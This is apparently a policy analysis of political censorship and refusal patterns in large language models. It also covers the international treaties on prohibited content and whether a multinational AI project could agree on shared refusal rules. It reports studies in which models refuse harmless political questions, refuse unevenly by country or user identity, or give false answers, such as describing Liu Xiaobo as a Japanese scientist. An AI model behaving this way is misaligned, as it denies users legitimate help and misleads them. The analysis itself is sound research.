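Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, define censorship as restrictions on content that a government mandates and companies apply. Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, define it as the subset of refusals that suppress politically sensitive content, whether because of laws, norms or other outside pressures. If an American company decided, without a government order, that its model should avoid questions about abortion,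 the model's refusals could be censorship under the second definition but not the first. In a joint project this difference would mostly disappear, because governments would approve the refusal rules.

Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models from 2023 and 2025. They drew the questions from events that censors had removed from social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the questions, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8%, and GPT-4o refused none.

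Some models gave false answers instead. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist who had worked on nuclear weapons technology. This could be deliberate, or an ordinary error by a model that had seen little about him in training. Other refusals were hard to explain by the question alone. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, it gave none, possibly because rocks nearby carry an inscription praising Mao Zedong.

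The study tested several explanations other than government pressure. If Chinese training data were the main cause, each model should refuse much more in Chinese than in English. The models did refuse more in Chinese, but this difference was smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. If Chinese companies built more cautious or less capable products, their models should refuse harmless questions too, but the gap between the two groups was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions. ChatGLM, which refused least among the Chinese models, came out before China's rules on generative AI took effect. That fits the government pressure explanation, but ChatGLM's academic origins could explain its lower refusal rate equally well.

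This is good circumstantial evidence that regulation matters, though Pan and Xu say they have not shown it to be the cause. Their count of refusals is also rough, because they searched short replies for phrases such as "sorry", "I cannot" and "I do not know". An honest admission of ignorance could therefore count as a refusal, and a long evasive reply would be missed.

Liu and colleagues looked for a difference by country of origin in another way, and what they found was weak. They took 58 requests for help with political harms, such as rigging an election or suppressing an opposition, and matched them with 58 nonpolitical harmful requests of similar severity. Chinese models refused 88.8% of the political requests and 100% of the others. American models refused 64.7% and 94.3%. If Chinese models are especially strict about politics, the first difference should be smaller than the second:

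(88.8 − 100.0) − (64.7 − 94.3) = 18.4 points.

The gap looks substantial, but it rests on only eight models. Of the 70 ways to label four of the eight as Chinese, about a quarter would produce a gap at least as large (p = 0.243). The gap vanished when the researchers left out GPT-4o and Gemini. Gemini had refused only 20.7% of the political requests. Refusing to help rig an election is also hard to call censorship, so a high score might just as well reflect good safety training.

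The comparison within each model is much stronger evidence, because a model's general caution can't explain why it refuses to draft a petition for one country and drafts it for another. But that comparison can't show that regulation caused the pattern either, since a developer's home country affects its training data, staff and market as well as the laws it operates under.

Yadav and colleagues tried to separate safety from censorship by removing the harmful part of a prompt. They started from censored tweets and a collection of prompts that are sensitive in China, adapted the latter to other countries, and ended up with 3,600 prompts. They then extracted the topic of each prompt and asked only whether the model could answer questions about it. Since that question contains nothing dangerous, they treated a refusal as censorship. If R is a model's refusal rate on the original prompts and C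 its rate on the topics alone, then

S = 1 − C/R

is the share of refusals that disappears along with the harmful wording.

For Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, R was 32.5% and C was 0.9%, so S was about 97%. DeepSeek trained Llama 3.3 70B further on the output of its own R1 model, and for the resulting model R was 25.8% and C was 11.8%, so S was 54%. Something in that extra training apparently made the model more reluctant to discuss political topics. GPT-4o had an S of 81%.

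The method has weaknesses, though. A model may reply that it can answer questions about Tibet and then refuse the next one. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, seemed to censor the most, with a C of 26.7%, but 87% of its replies to the topic questions were irrelevant or nonsensical. Yadav and colleagues excluded those, so the rate is based on about one in eight of its replies.

They also concluded that refusals do not differ across countries, which seems to contradict Liu and colleagues, but the results behind that conclusion are less clear. The models complied most often with prompts about the United States and France, and refused most often on China and Russia. A model that refused a lot about one country did tend to refuse a lot about others. A language model had also rewritten the prompts, so those for different countries differed in more than the place names. Liu and colleagues' test is better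 suited to this question.

### Gaza, abortion and North Korea

There is less evidence on subjects other than China, and much of it comes from studies that were mainly about something else. But it is enough to show that models from non-Chinese companies also refuse unevenly.

*Framing the Narrative* (2026) tested models on political topics using prompts that included a biography of the user. Llama 3.1 8B refused 59% of the prompts about Gaza, about twice its overall rate, but rarely refused on climate, health care or gun control. Claude Haiku 5.5, by contrast, refused 72% of the prompts about abortion and only 4.5% of those about Gaza. Abortion was also the most refused topic for Gemini (30%) and GPT-6 Luna (17%). All of these models come from American companies, so knowing a developer's country would not be enough to predict which subjects its model avoids.

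The same study found that refusal rates varied with the user's identity. Llama 3.1 8B refused 43% of prompts when the biography described an Indigenous user and 25% when it described a mixed-race user. A model following a refusal rule that is neutral as written can still refuse some groups more often than others.

In *ConsistencyAI* (2025), 95 of 37,500 queries produced no usable reply, and 67 of those 95 concerned the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. All 67 were sent to two models from the French company Mistral. A hidden filter might have caused these failures. But because there were very few of them, and they were technical errors rather than refusals, they are a reason to investigate Mistral's models but not evidence of a policy.

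How often a model helps only one side of a conflict is a more useful measure than how often it refuses overall. *Poli-Bias* (2026) used pairs of prompts about international political conflicts. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B refused at nearly the same rate, 21.1% and 22.2%, but Qwen was far less even-handed. It refused just one prompt of a pair in 18.0% of cases, compared with 3.8% for GPT-OSS. Google's Gemma 4 almost never refused.

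*Poli-Bias* suggests that models may refuse one version of a hypothetical because they treat it as less believable than the other, so one-sided refusals do not necessarily show that a model favors a country. Users who ask about the refused version still get less help.

Many bias tests would miss all of this because they discard refusals before scoring. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) examined the discarded refusals and found that Llama 3.1 had refused 43 of 60 prompts involving North Koreans and 20 of 60 involving Americans, while Gemma 3 and a Mistral model had refused none. A model with such a gap could still do well on a test that scores only the answers it wrote.

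Russian models resemble the Chinese ones more closely. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) asked models about political figures in several languages. The Russian chatbots GigaChat and YandexGPT refused very often in Russian, and models from Chinese companies refused more often about Chinese figures than about others. However, Claude and GPT also refused more often in Chinese than in other languages, which their home government's preferences would hardly explain. Some refusals only stated that the model had no information about the person.

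Kashmir seems to have no comparable test of refusals.

### Political slant without a refusal

A model's answers can also favor one political side even if it never refuses a question. For *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (2026), Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues asked 19 models in late 2024 to describe 3,991 politically relevant people, such as Edward Snowden. In a new conversation, each model then rated how positive its own description was on a five-point scale. The researchers tested each model in up to six languages. Asking for a description is more realistic than giving a chatbot a political questionnaire, because it resembles what an ordinary user might type.

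American models answering in English were more favorable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists than Chinese models answering in Chinese were. The Chinese models were more favorable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. But models from the same country also differed widely. Google's Gemini was more favorable than other American models to people associated with equality and sustainability, while xAI's Grok favored those associated with national sovereignty. Among the Chinese models, Alibaba's Qwen was more favorable to the United States and Europe than Baidu's model was, possibly because Alibaba wants customers abroad.

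Buyl and colleagues argue that neutrality is itself a cultural and ideological idea, and they don't accept that any of these models is the neutral one. They warn that governments could abuse efforts to enforce neutrality, and would prefer transparency and a variety of models. This is a serious problem for a joint project, which would produce one model for several governments. But their argument leaves room for a more modest standard that doesn't require a definition of neutrality. A model should treat matching petitions in two countries alike, or at least be able to give a reason for the difference.

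Some of the slant gets into models before anyone writes a refusal rule. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, traced it to training data. They compared the Chinese-language part of CulturaX, a large public collection of training text, with news that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, shared long passages with that news, about 41 times as many as came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular leaders and political institutions, the share was between 3% and 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would still leave most of them in.

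Waight and colleagues then gave Llama 2, an older Meta model, extra training on different kinds of Chinese text. After training on 6,400 scripted news articles, it answered questions about China more favorably than the original model almost 80% of the time. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, it answered that China is a democratic country. Ordinary Chinese web text also made the model's answers more favorable, but less so.

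Commercial models show signs of the same influence. Human raters compared GPT-3.5's answers to questions about China in the two languages, without knowing which was which, and judged the Chinese answer more favorable to the government 75% of the time. They found no difference on other subjects. Across 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders, models tended to be more favorable to the government in the local language where the press was less free. Other differences between those countries could contribute to this pattern, and nobody outside the companies knows exactly what the commercial models trained on. The Llama experiment shows that state media can have this effect, but it doesn't measure how much they have affected ChatGPT or Claude.

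Even if the members of a joint project shared only pretraining, they would have to decide whose state media to include in the training data, and how much of it.

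## Which kinds of harmful content have states agreed to prohibit?

The United States, Russia, China, Iran and Israel have all joined a 2000 UN protocol that requires them to outlaw child pornography. All five also belong to the 1948 Genocide Convention, which requires them to punish direct and public incitement to genocide. Governments that disagree about who is a terrorist, or which country Crimea is in, have still agreed to ban the production of several kinds of content. They have also banned some acts that an AI might be asked to help with. In most cases they reached agreement by describing one narrow act and leaving the general question unsettled.

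### Treaties about bombs and money

The 1997 treaty on terrorist bombings makes it a crime to place or detonate an explosive or other lethal device in a public place, government facility, transport system or infrastructure facility. The bomber must intend to kill or seriously injure people, or to cause destruction that leads to major economic loss. A prosecutor doesn't have to prove a political motive or membership in a terrorist group. About 170 states have joined, including India and Pakistan.

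The 2005 treaty on nuclear terrorism took seven years to negotiate, partly because states disagreed about whether it should cover their own nuclear weapons. The treaty makes it a crime to possess radioactive material with intent to kill, injure or cause substantial damage, but explicitly leaves open whether states may lawfully use nuclear weapons. Both nuclear powers and their critics could therefore join without changing their position on that question.

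The 1999 treaty on financing terrorism had to be more general, since money given to an armed group can pay for almost any kind of attack. Article 2(1)(a) covers funds for the offenses in nine earlier treaties. Article 2(1)(b) adds funds for any other act intended to kill or seriously injure a civilian, or anyone else not taking an active part in the hostilities of an armed conflict. The purpose of that act must be intimidation or coercion, as in the draft general convention.

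Article 2(1)(b) of the treaty is very close to a definition of terrorism, and about 190 states have joined. It is narrower than the draft because it leaves out property damage and does not protect soldiers who are fighting. It would probably not cover an attack in which residents of an occupied province blew up an army truck, but it would cover the bombing of a civilian bus. Most people would probably make the same distinction.

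When Egypt, Jordan and Syria joined the treaty, each declared that it did not regard resistance to foreign occupation as terrorism under article 2(1)(b), a position that might exempt even the bus bombing. Several Western governments objected that these declarations defeated the treaty's purpose. The same dispute has blocked the general convention, but here it appeared in a few states' declarations and didn't stop the others from adopting the text.

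In October 2004, a month after Chechen militants seized a school in Beslan, Russia, the Security Council unanimously adopted resolution 1566. It describes criminal acts that meet three conditions:

- The offender intends to cause death or serious injury, or takes hostages.
- The purpose is to provoke terror, intimidate a population or compel a government or international organization.
- The act is already an offense under one of the existing treaties on terrorism.

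Under the resolution, no political, ideological or religious consideration can justify such acts. The Council did not call these conditions a definition, and the third keeps them from creating any new crime. A labeller could use them to recognize the worst cases, but not to decide whether a whole movement is terrorist.

### Orders without a definition

Three years earlier, the Council had taken the opposite approach in Resolution 1373, which it adopted seventeen days after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The resolution obliged every state to make terrorist acts serious crimes in its own law, freeze terrorists' money, deny them safe haven, and share information. It did not define a terrorist act, and the committee that monitors compliance never did either.

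This was quick, and it led governments to pass many laws. But each government could comply using its own definition, so the resolution didn't bring them closer to agreeing on what counts as terrorism. A rule that an AI must refuse to help with "terrorism", without defining the term, could also be adopted quickly but would leave the same disagreement in place.

The Council came closer to regulating content in 2005, when Resolution 1624 called on states to prohibit incitement to commit terrorist acts. Its preamble also rejects attempts to glorify terrorist acts that may incite further ones. The eulogy for the separatist leader would fall outside that wording if it honored him without encouraging anyone to copy him, provided the reader accepted that distinction.

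### What the cybercrime convention left out

The best recent evidence of which content states will agree to prohibit comes from the UN Convention against Cybercrime, because governments proposed a long list of forbidden speech and then had to decide what to keep. The idea for the convention came from Russia, which first presented a draft in 2016 at a forum hosted by its security service, according to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’*. In December 2019 the General Assembly voted to start negotiations, with 79 states in favor, 60 against and 33 abstaining.

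According to GI-TOC (2022), a research network on organized crime, the European Union initially wanted a short list of crimes that depend on computers, such as hacking, while Russia and its allies wanted to include content and threats to national security such as terrorism. Russia's draft had an offense of extremism, which would have made it a crime to distribute material calling for illegal acts motivated by hatred, such as political, ideological or religious hatred, or to justify such acts. Other articles covered incitement to "subversive" activities and advocating or justifying terrorism. A prosecutor could have used the terrorism article against the eulogy.

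In November 2022 the committee's chair released a first joint text, which kept almost everything that states had suggested, according to Walker. The United Nations' *Consolidated negotiating document on the general provisions and the provisions on criminalization* (2022) would even have made willful plagiarism on a commercial scale a crime. A letter that Media Rights Agenda (2022) published that December objected to the speech offenses because international law has no uniform definition of terrorism or extremism, and many states exploit the gap to prosecute critics.

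Nearly all of the speech offenses had disappeared by August 2024. Walker and Oliveira (2024), in *The final call*, list ten that survived. Seven are technical, such as illegal access to a computer system and computer fraud. The other three concern content or messages:

- online child sexual abuse material (article 14)
- soliciting or grooming a child for a sexual offense (article 15)
- sharing intimate images without the consent of the person in them (article 16)

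Just Security credits a coalition of democracies with this result and names Russia, China, Iran and India among the states that wanted to punish speech promoting terrorism and extremism. Cuba's delegate complained in the final debate that the treaty left out terrorism, hate messages and the use of technology to overthrow the state, according to Digital Watch's transcript, *(16th meeting) Reconvened concluding session of the Ad Hoc Committee* (2024).

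Although the states did not agree on what extremism is, the treaty's rules on evidence could still be used in extremism cases. States can ask each other for electronic evidence of any "serious crime", defined as one with a maximum sentence of at least four years. Russia's law against false information about its army qualifies because even the basic offense carries up to five years. If the treaty were in force between them, Russia could ask another member for a user's messages in such a case. Under article 40(22), the other state could refuse if it had substantial grounds to believe that Russia wanted to punish the person for their political opinions.

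### Seven votes on one afternoon

The chair hoped to approve the text by consensus on August 8, 2024, but Iran demanded votes on deleting seven provisions, one of them jointly with the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Each deletion needed a two-thirds majority, and all seven fell far short, according to the United Nations' *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee to Elaborate a Comprehensive International Convention* (2024).

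| What Iran wanted to delete | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 6(2), which says the treaty does not permit the suppression of human rights | 23 | 102 | 26 |
| "And without right" in the article on child abuse material | 44 | 98 | 11 |
| The option to limit which child abuse material is a crime | 51 | 94 | 10 |
| "And without right" in the article on intimate images | 38 | 99 | 13 |
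| A paragraph on intimate images of people under 18 | 34 | 99 | 19 |
| Article 24, on safeguards for investigations | 11 | 110 | 30 |
| Article 40(22), the right to refuse help with political or discriminatory cases | 25 | 109 | 17 |

Iran got the most support on child abuse material, where one would expect the least disagreement. Its supporters thought the text was too lenient. Iran argued that nobody can have a "right" to such material, so the words "without right" could only create loopholes. Defenders of the wording wanted to protect police and courts that handle the material as evidence. Iran's delegate replied that officers who catch criminals are not committing the crime.

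The option to limit the offense matters more for AI. A state can restrict the crime to material about an existing person, which could leave computer-generated pictures of an invented child legal, or to visual material, which could leave a written story legal. States also disagreed about teenagers who take pictures of themselves. Under the 2022 draft, governments were to take due account of the need to avoid treating such children as criminals, but under the final text they only "may take steps" to exclude them.

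Most of this disagreement is about whom to punish, and a refusal rule doesn't punish anyone. A government that would never prosecute a novelist over a fictional scene may be content for a chatbot to refuse to write it. OpenAI already goes further than the treaty's minimum by requiring its models to refuse sexual content involving minors even in fiction. Few governments, if any, would have an interest in weakening that rule.

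States also didn't vote in two consistent blocs. India sided with Iran against the human rights paragraph and article 40(22), but opposed Iran in all four votes on children and intimate images. Russia voted with Iran all seven times. After the last vote, the committee approved the whole convention without a vote, and Iran said it did not regard the disputed provisions as agreed.

### Signed by 96, ratified by three

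The General Assembly adopted the UN Convention against Cybercrime by consensus in December 2024, and 72 states signed it in Hanoi in October 2025. By December 4, 2026, 96 states had signed (Propp, 2026, *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*). Germany, Canada, India and the Netherlands signed during 2026 (Dutch Treaty Database, *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*). The United States has not signed.

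Only Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam have ratified the convention, which needs 40 ratifications to take effect. Qatar, the first to ratify, rejected articles 14, 15 and 16, the convention's three content offenses. It said in its reservation that they contradict Islamic law, national legislation and the country's social and cultural values (United Nations, 2026). Qatar presumably still wants child abuse punished, so its objection is more likely to be that article 16 punishes sharing an intimate image only when the person in it did not consent, which implies that sharing with consent can be acceptable. Qatar would not object to a model that refused all of this content, but it might object to one that helped two adults exchange intimate images.

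Russia plans to ratify with reservations too, according to Meduza. The speech offenses could also return, because the resolution that adopted the treaty gave the committee a mandate to negotiate a protocol on additional crimes. In January 2026, however, the committee failed to agree even on rules of procedure. Tennant reported that Russia and the African Group opposed giving civil society and companies broad access to the meetings, and that talks on a protocol would have to wait until states settled this. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) reports that the dispute was still open in late November. The committee meets again in January 2027, which Propp considers another opening for Russia's efforts to control information. Any protocol is probably years away, since the convention needs 60 members before they can consider adopting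 one.

### Weapons that almost nobody defends

States agree most firmly on chemical and biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has nearly 190 members, and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has 193. Both define what they prohibit mainly by its purpose. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted use, such as industry or medicine, and its type and quantity fit that use. For example, the convention allows a waterworks to store chlorine but prohibits an army from putting it in shells.

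Neither treaty mentions information, but the chemical treaty forbids its members to assist anyone "in any way" in doing what it prohibits. A government could arguably breach that treaty if a chatbot it owned gave out a usable recipe for nerve gas.

Resolution 1540, which the Security Council adopted unanimously in April 2004, extended the prohibition to individuals and groups. Every state must outlaw attempts by "non-State actors" to make, acquire or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, as well as helping them do so. A non-State actor is anyone not acting under the lawful authority of a state. The resolution mentions terrorist purposes only as a particular concern, so the ban applies whatever a group's cause, even to a liberation movement whose cause is just, and a court never has to decide whether the accused is a terrorist.

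A refusal rule could use that wording almost unchanged. Drafters would still have to decide how much detail an AI may give, because a student and a poisoner may ask the same question about how nerve agents work. Governments have had little reason to negotiate that point. They have also disagreed about some chemicals that police might use. The treaty permits tear gas for riot control, and members declared only in 2021, over Russia's opposition, that spraying drugs that act on the central nervous system is not a legitimate form of law enforcement.

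### Hate speech: a shared text with exceptions

Article 20 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights shows what can happen when states agree on words about ideas. Its first paragraph requires states to prohibit propaganda for war. Its second requires them to prohibit "advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred" that constitutes incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence. More than 170 states have joined the covenant, which dates from 1966. (China has signed it but never ratified it.)

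Many Western governments opposed article 20 during drafting, and several limited it when they joined the treaty. The United States declared that the article does not require it to restrict speech protected by its constitution. The United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand reserved the right not to pass further laws on the subject. The Netherlands did not accept the paragraph on war propaganda. These are five of the nine countries that Forethought proposed as founders of a joint AI project, so even that group of close allies has no common obligation on hate speech.

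Part of the trouble is that "hostility" describes a feeling, which is much harder to recognize than violence. In July 2023, after protesters burned copies of the Quran in Sweden, the Human Rights Council voted 28 to 12, with 7 abstentions, for a resolution that used the language of article 20 and called on states to prevent and prosecute such acts. The United States and the European members that voted no condemned the burnings but did not accept that the law should forbid them. Both sides could cite the same covenant, because its article 19 protects free expression.

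States have agreed much more easily to prohibit incitement to genocide. The United States made it a crime in 1988, despite its strong protection of speech, and an international court convicted Rwandan broadcasters and a newspaper editor of it in 2003. Agreement is easier because the speaker must be urging people to commit a specific and extremely serious crime.

### What do the successful agreements have in common?

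In nearly all of these prohibitions, someone can recognize the forbidden act without judging the cause behind it. A bomb in a station, a child's age and a missing consent form are facts, at least in principle. States dropped or qualified the terms "extremism" and "hostility", which require an opinion about ideas. The financing treaty is a partial exception because applying it involves judging the purpose of an attack, but only whether the attacker wanted to frighten or coerce people, not whether the attacker was right.

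Some of the agreement also depends on governments exempting themselves. The bombing and nuclear treaties do not cover the activities of armed forces, and resolution 1540 applies only to people not acting under a state's authority. The chemical weapons ban does bind governments, and disputes about it have shifted from the rule to the facts. International investigators found that Syria's air force had dropped chlorine on civilians after Syria joined the treaty. The government denied the attacks but did not argue that they were allowed.

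These cases may be a poor guide, because states write treaties on subjects where they already agree. Perhaps better drafting could not have saved "extremism". The cybercrime talks are some evidence against this, since the same governments debated both wide and narrow categories and kept several of the narrow ones. But they kept them partly by outvoting Iran, and Qatar's reservation shows that outvoting a state can settle little.

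### How many refusals would this cover?

No published data shows what share of AI refusals involve content that states have agreed to prohibit. Developers do not appear to release counts of their models' refusals by harm category. Researchers test models with prompts they wrote or selected themselves, so their results don't show what ordinary users ask for. A good estimate would need a random sample of real conversations, with each refusal matched to a treaty or to national laws.

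The twelve hazard categories in MLCommons' AILuminate benchmark allow a rough count of the subjects on which states agree, though not of the requests they agree an AI should refuse. Two categories, child sexual exploitation and indiscriminate weapons, are each centred on a nearly universal treaty. Hate is covered by article 20, to which some states have entered reservations. The categories for violent and nonviolent crimes are mixed, but every state punishes murder, theft and fraud even without a treaty, and this ordinary criminal law may well cover more requests than all the treaties together. The remaining seven categories include defamation, pornography and advice on elections, where national rules differ widely. By this count, states substantially agree on between two and five of the twelve categories.

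Agreement among states would look greater if prohibitions were weighted by the harm at stake rather than counted. A single successful request for help with a biological weapon could lead to more deaths than every disputed eulogy, map and pamphlet combined, and governments as hostile to each other as the United States and Iran have accepted the same prohibition on such help.

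## How would the members of a joint project split, and could careful drafting prevent it?

Governments running a chatbot together would have to agree on more than refusing to help with biological weapons, because most political requests are far milder and each government worries about different ones.

### Six members and five requests

Suppose the United States, France, India, Türkiye, Saudi Arabia and China own one chatbot, and users ask it for five things:

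1. a eulogy for Ismail Haniyeh, the Hamas leader who died in an assassination in Tehran in July 2024, which praises his life but no attack
2. an invitation to a charity dinner that followers of the preacher Fethullah Gülen are holding
3. a news summary that calls Russia's invasion of Ukraine "aggression"
4. a school map of India
5. a petition asking the user's own government to free political prisoners

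None of this would help anyone hurt people. The table is inferred from each state's laws, terrorist lists, court cases and UN votes. No government has announced how it would want a chatbot to handle these requests.

| Request | United States | France | India | Türkiye | Saudi Arabia | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haniyeh eulogy | Answer: lists Hamas, but independent praise is legal | Refusal: public praise of terrorism is a crime | Answer: does not list Hamas | Answer: held a day of mourning for him | Probably refusal: a court jailed dozens of people over links to Hamas in 2021 | Answer: hosted Hamas for talks in 2024 |
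| Gülen dinner | Answer: Gülen lived there until his death | Answer: the EU does not list the movement | Answer: does not list the movement | Refusal: calls the movement terrorist | Probably refusal: the OIC, to which it belongs, adopted Türkiye's label in 2016 | Answer: does not list the movement |
| "Aggression" | Unclear: voted for the word in 2022 and against a text blaming Russia in 2025 | Answer: voted for the word in 2022 | Other wording: "conflict" | Answer: voted for the word in 2022 | Answer: voted for the word in 2022 | Other wording: "Ukraine crisis" |
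| Map of India | Kashmir marked as disputed | Kashmir marked as disputed | Only the official Indian map | Kashmir marked as disputed | Kashmir marked as disputed | Only the standard Chinese map |
| Petition | Answer: a constitutional right | Answer: legal | Answer: legal | Depends on the cause: prosecuted hundreds of academics over a 2016 peace petition | Refusal: jailed three men in 2005 who had petitioned for a constitutional monarchy | Refusal, or official channels only: jailed Liu Xiaobo over a 2008 call for reform |

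Only six of the thirty cells favor a refusal, so most governments apparently have no objection to most of these requests. Yet the six governments never all agree on a request, and they don't form stable blocs. France would object to the eulogy and Türkiye would want it written, but they would swap sides on the dinner invitation.

The outcome therefore depends heavily on the voting rule. If each member had one vote and a majority decided, the chatbot would write the eulogy and the invitation. If any member could veto an answer, the chatbot would refuse both, along with the petition, and would have no agreed word for the war or map to use.

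A refusal can offend a government as much as an answer can. In August 2024 Türkiye blocked Instagram for more than a week. Two days earlier, a senior official had accused the platform of preventing people from posting condolences for Haniyeh. Turkish officials would presumably be no more patient with a chatbot that their own government partly owned.

The table probably overstates the disagreement in one respect. French law punishes people who praise terrorism in public, so France might tolerate a chatbot that drafted the eulogy in private and left the user to risk publishing it. The five requests also come from well-known disputes, so they don't show how often the members would disagree in ordinary use.

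### If only democracies joined

With only the United States, France and India as members, the splits over the dinner and the petition disappear. Three others remain. France would still object to the eulogy, India would still require its own map, and the three governments would still describe the war differently. (Türkiye holds competitive elections, so the members might have to argue about whether it counted as a democracy.)

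Whether the members agree about banned organizations depends on which organization a user names. Sikhs for Justice, a group based in New York, runs unofficial referendums on an independent Sikh state in India. India banned the group in 2019, but it operates legally in the United States. The United States would consider a leaflet giving the date and place of one of its votes ordinary political speech, while India would consider it support for separatism.

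A club of closer allies would agree on more, because leaving out the authoritarian states removes most of the demands to refuse peaceful politics. None of the nine founding members that Forethought proposes has a map law like India's. But they would still disagree about praise for armed groups, such as the eulogy, because Britain and Germany both ban Hamas and restrict support for it far more than American law does. The word "aggression" would also divide them, at least while Washington's position on the war differs from that of its European partners.

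### Why a model is harder to agree on than a treaty

Diplomats often deal with such splits by leaving a word undefined, as in resolution 1373, so that each government can apply its own definition at home. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) explains why lawmakers do the same. If a law can be read in several ways, each lawmaker can assume their preferred reading and vote for the law. Agencies, courts and later legislatures then narrow the meaning, and a losing party can appeal.

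The members can't each apply their own definition of "terrorism" to a single model, as they can at home. When a user asks for the Haniyeh eulogy, the model either writes it or doesn't, and training has pushed it toward one or the other even if the members never discussed the case. He and colleagues write that what a model is aligned towards depends on the interpretation somebody used when applying the rule. So if the members leave "terrorism" undefined, whoever trains the model decides what it means.

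He and colleagues use an example from GPT-4 to show how much interpretation can matter. They gave the model Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to injure a human being or to let one come to harm through inaction, and asked it to run an elevator during a deadly epidemic. When a couple who hadn't heard about the lockdown asked for the lobby, the model locked them in for their own safety. When it was later told that time had passed, it applied the same laws and let them out, because further confinement might do more harm than good.

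Courts can also resolve contradictions in a way that would not work for a joint project. Under one American rule of interpretation, if a legislature adopts two truly contradictory provisions at once, neither takes effect. A project could strike out a French rule and a Turkish rule that contradicted each other, but the model would still have to respond when a user asked for a eulogy, without either rule to guide it.

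Training can even create a voting rule that nobody chose. In the scheme behind GPT-5, a reply earns its helpfulness multiplied by its compliance with the rules. Suppose each of the six members scores the eulogy's compliance, and that the project averages the scores. Four members give it 1, while France and Saudi Arabia give it 0.2. The average is about 0.73. With a helpfulness of 0.9, the eulogy earns 0.66, compared with 0.4 for a polite refusal, so the model learns to write it for everyone, including users in Paris. If k members object, the average compliance is

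s = 1 − 0.8k/6,

and the eulogy earns less than the refusal only when s falls below about 0.44, which takes five objectors. If the graders had rated the eulogy's helpfulness at 0.5, two objectors would have been enough. The size of the majority would depend on a helpfulness score that no government had negotiated.

Control over the graders would not guarantee control over the model either. Buyl and colleagues compared how human labellers and AI systems ranked principles that conflicted. On one dataset, a reward model ordered 14% of the pairs of principles differently from the humans, and a Llama chatbot trained with such reward models ordered 71% differently. These were small models, and developers have better methods now, but a government that had approved the labels would still want to test the finished product. Razeghi adds that the test should use replies the model writes itself, because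 an audit that only asks the model to judge prepared replies can miss how often it refuses or asks a question instead of answering.

Few authors have argued directly about whether states could agree on one model's refusals. Work by He and colleagues deals with American law and a company's rules, not with governments. A short passage in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) perhaps comes closest. It considers building a common specification into AI systems, but warns that countries may not accept one because they may fear the effects of a model that does not put their national interests first. It rates feasibility as "Medium (but maybe very difficult)" and estimates the time needed as 1 to 100 years, with a question mark. It also notes that checking whether a developer used the agreed specification would probably require rerunning parts of the training.

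The plans for joint projects add little on this point. The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* would give an independent expert board for "Mission Alignment" an advisory role and leave ultimate control with the member countries. That arrangement is sensible if the countries agree, but it would do little to help them settle a disagreement.

### Can the model adapt to the user?

A good reply to this argument is that a model doesn't have to treat every user alike. It could write the eulogy for a user in Istanbul and decline to write it for one in Paris, so each state would still apply the word within its own borders.

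Janowicz, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Truth?*, develop this idea under the name "geo-alignment". For any question and place, let L be the mix of replies that would be appropriate there and S the mix that the model gives. The model is geo-aligned if the difference between L and S stays below some tolerance for every question in every place. One way to measure the difference is

D = Σ L(o) × ln(L(o)/S(o)),

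summed over the possible replies o. Their example is whether someone can buy pseudoephedrine, a decongestant, without a prescription in the United States. They suppose that the right mix is 80% "with an ID", 15% "requires a prescription" and 5% "careful with doping". A model that nearly always replies "with an ID" scores 0.77. One that divides its replies 70, 20 and 10 scores 0.03, so it is much closer to the ideal.

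This works well for medicines, because state laws and sports rules supply most of L. For the eulogy, someone has to decide whether L comes from the government, the courts or public opinion, and the three can differ sharply within one country. Janowicz and colleagues also suggest that a model could infer that a region's regulations hold in its subregions. In Kashmir, the dispute is over which country the subregion belongs to, so this inference would work only if that were already settled.

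The model also has to identify where the user is, or which country's rules matter to them. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, tested which country's rules seven American and Chinese models assume when the prompt doesn't name a country. They submitted 60 short prompts, on subjects such as unemployment insurance and free expression, in English and Chinese under three sets of instructions. When the instructions demanded a single answer, 74.5% of the replies in English assumed American rules and 53.3% of those in Chinese assumed Chinese rules. All seven models showed this pattern. The prompts were artificially bare, and with no added instructions the models often gave general answers in English. Still, someone in Lyon who asked in Chinese about her right to protest could easily get an answer based on Chinese rules.

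A developer can reduce such errors by using location data or having the model ask the user. But some requests involve more than one country. A Saudi student in Paris may want a petition addressed to Riyadh, and a publisher may want one map for readers in both Delhi and Beijing. Context considerably narrows the argument from a single model, but the members would still need a shared rule for these cases and another for deciding which context counts.

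### Five ways to draft the rule

Drafters could try at least five approaches before giving up on a shared rule. Their results for the five requests would be roughly as follows.

| Drafting choice | Haniyeh eulogy | Gülen dinner | War report | Map of India | Petition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave "terrorism" undefined | Trainers decide | Trainers decide | Not covered | Not covered | Usually not covered |
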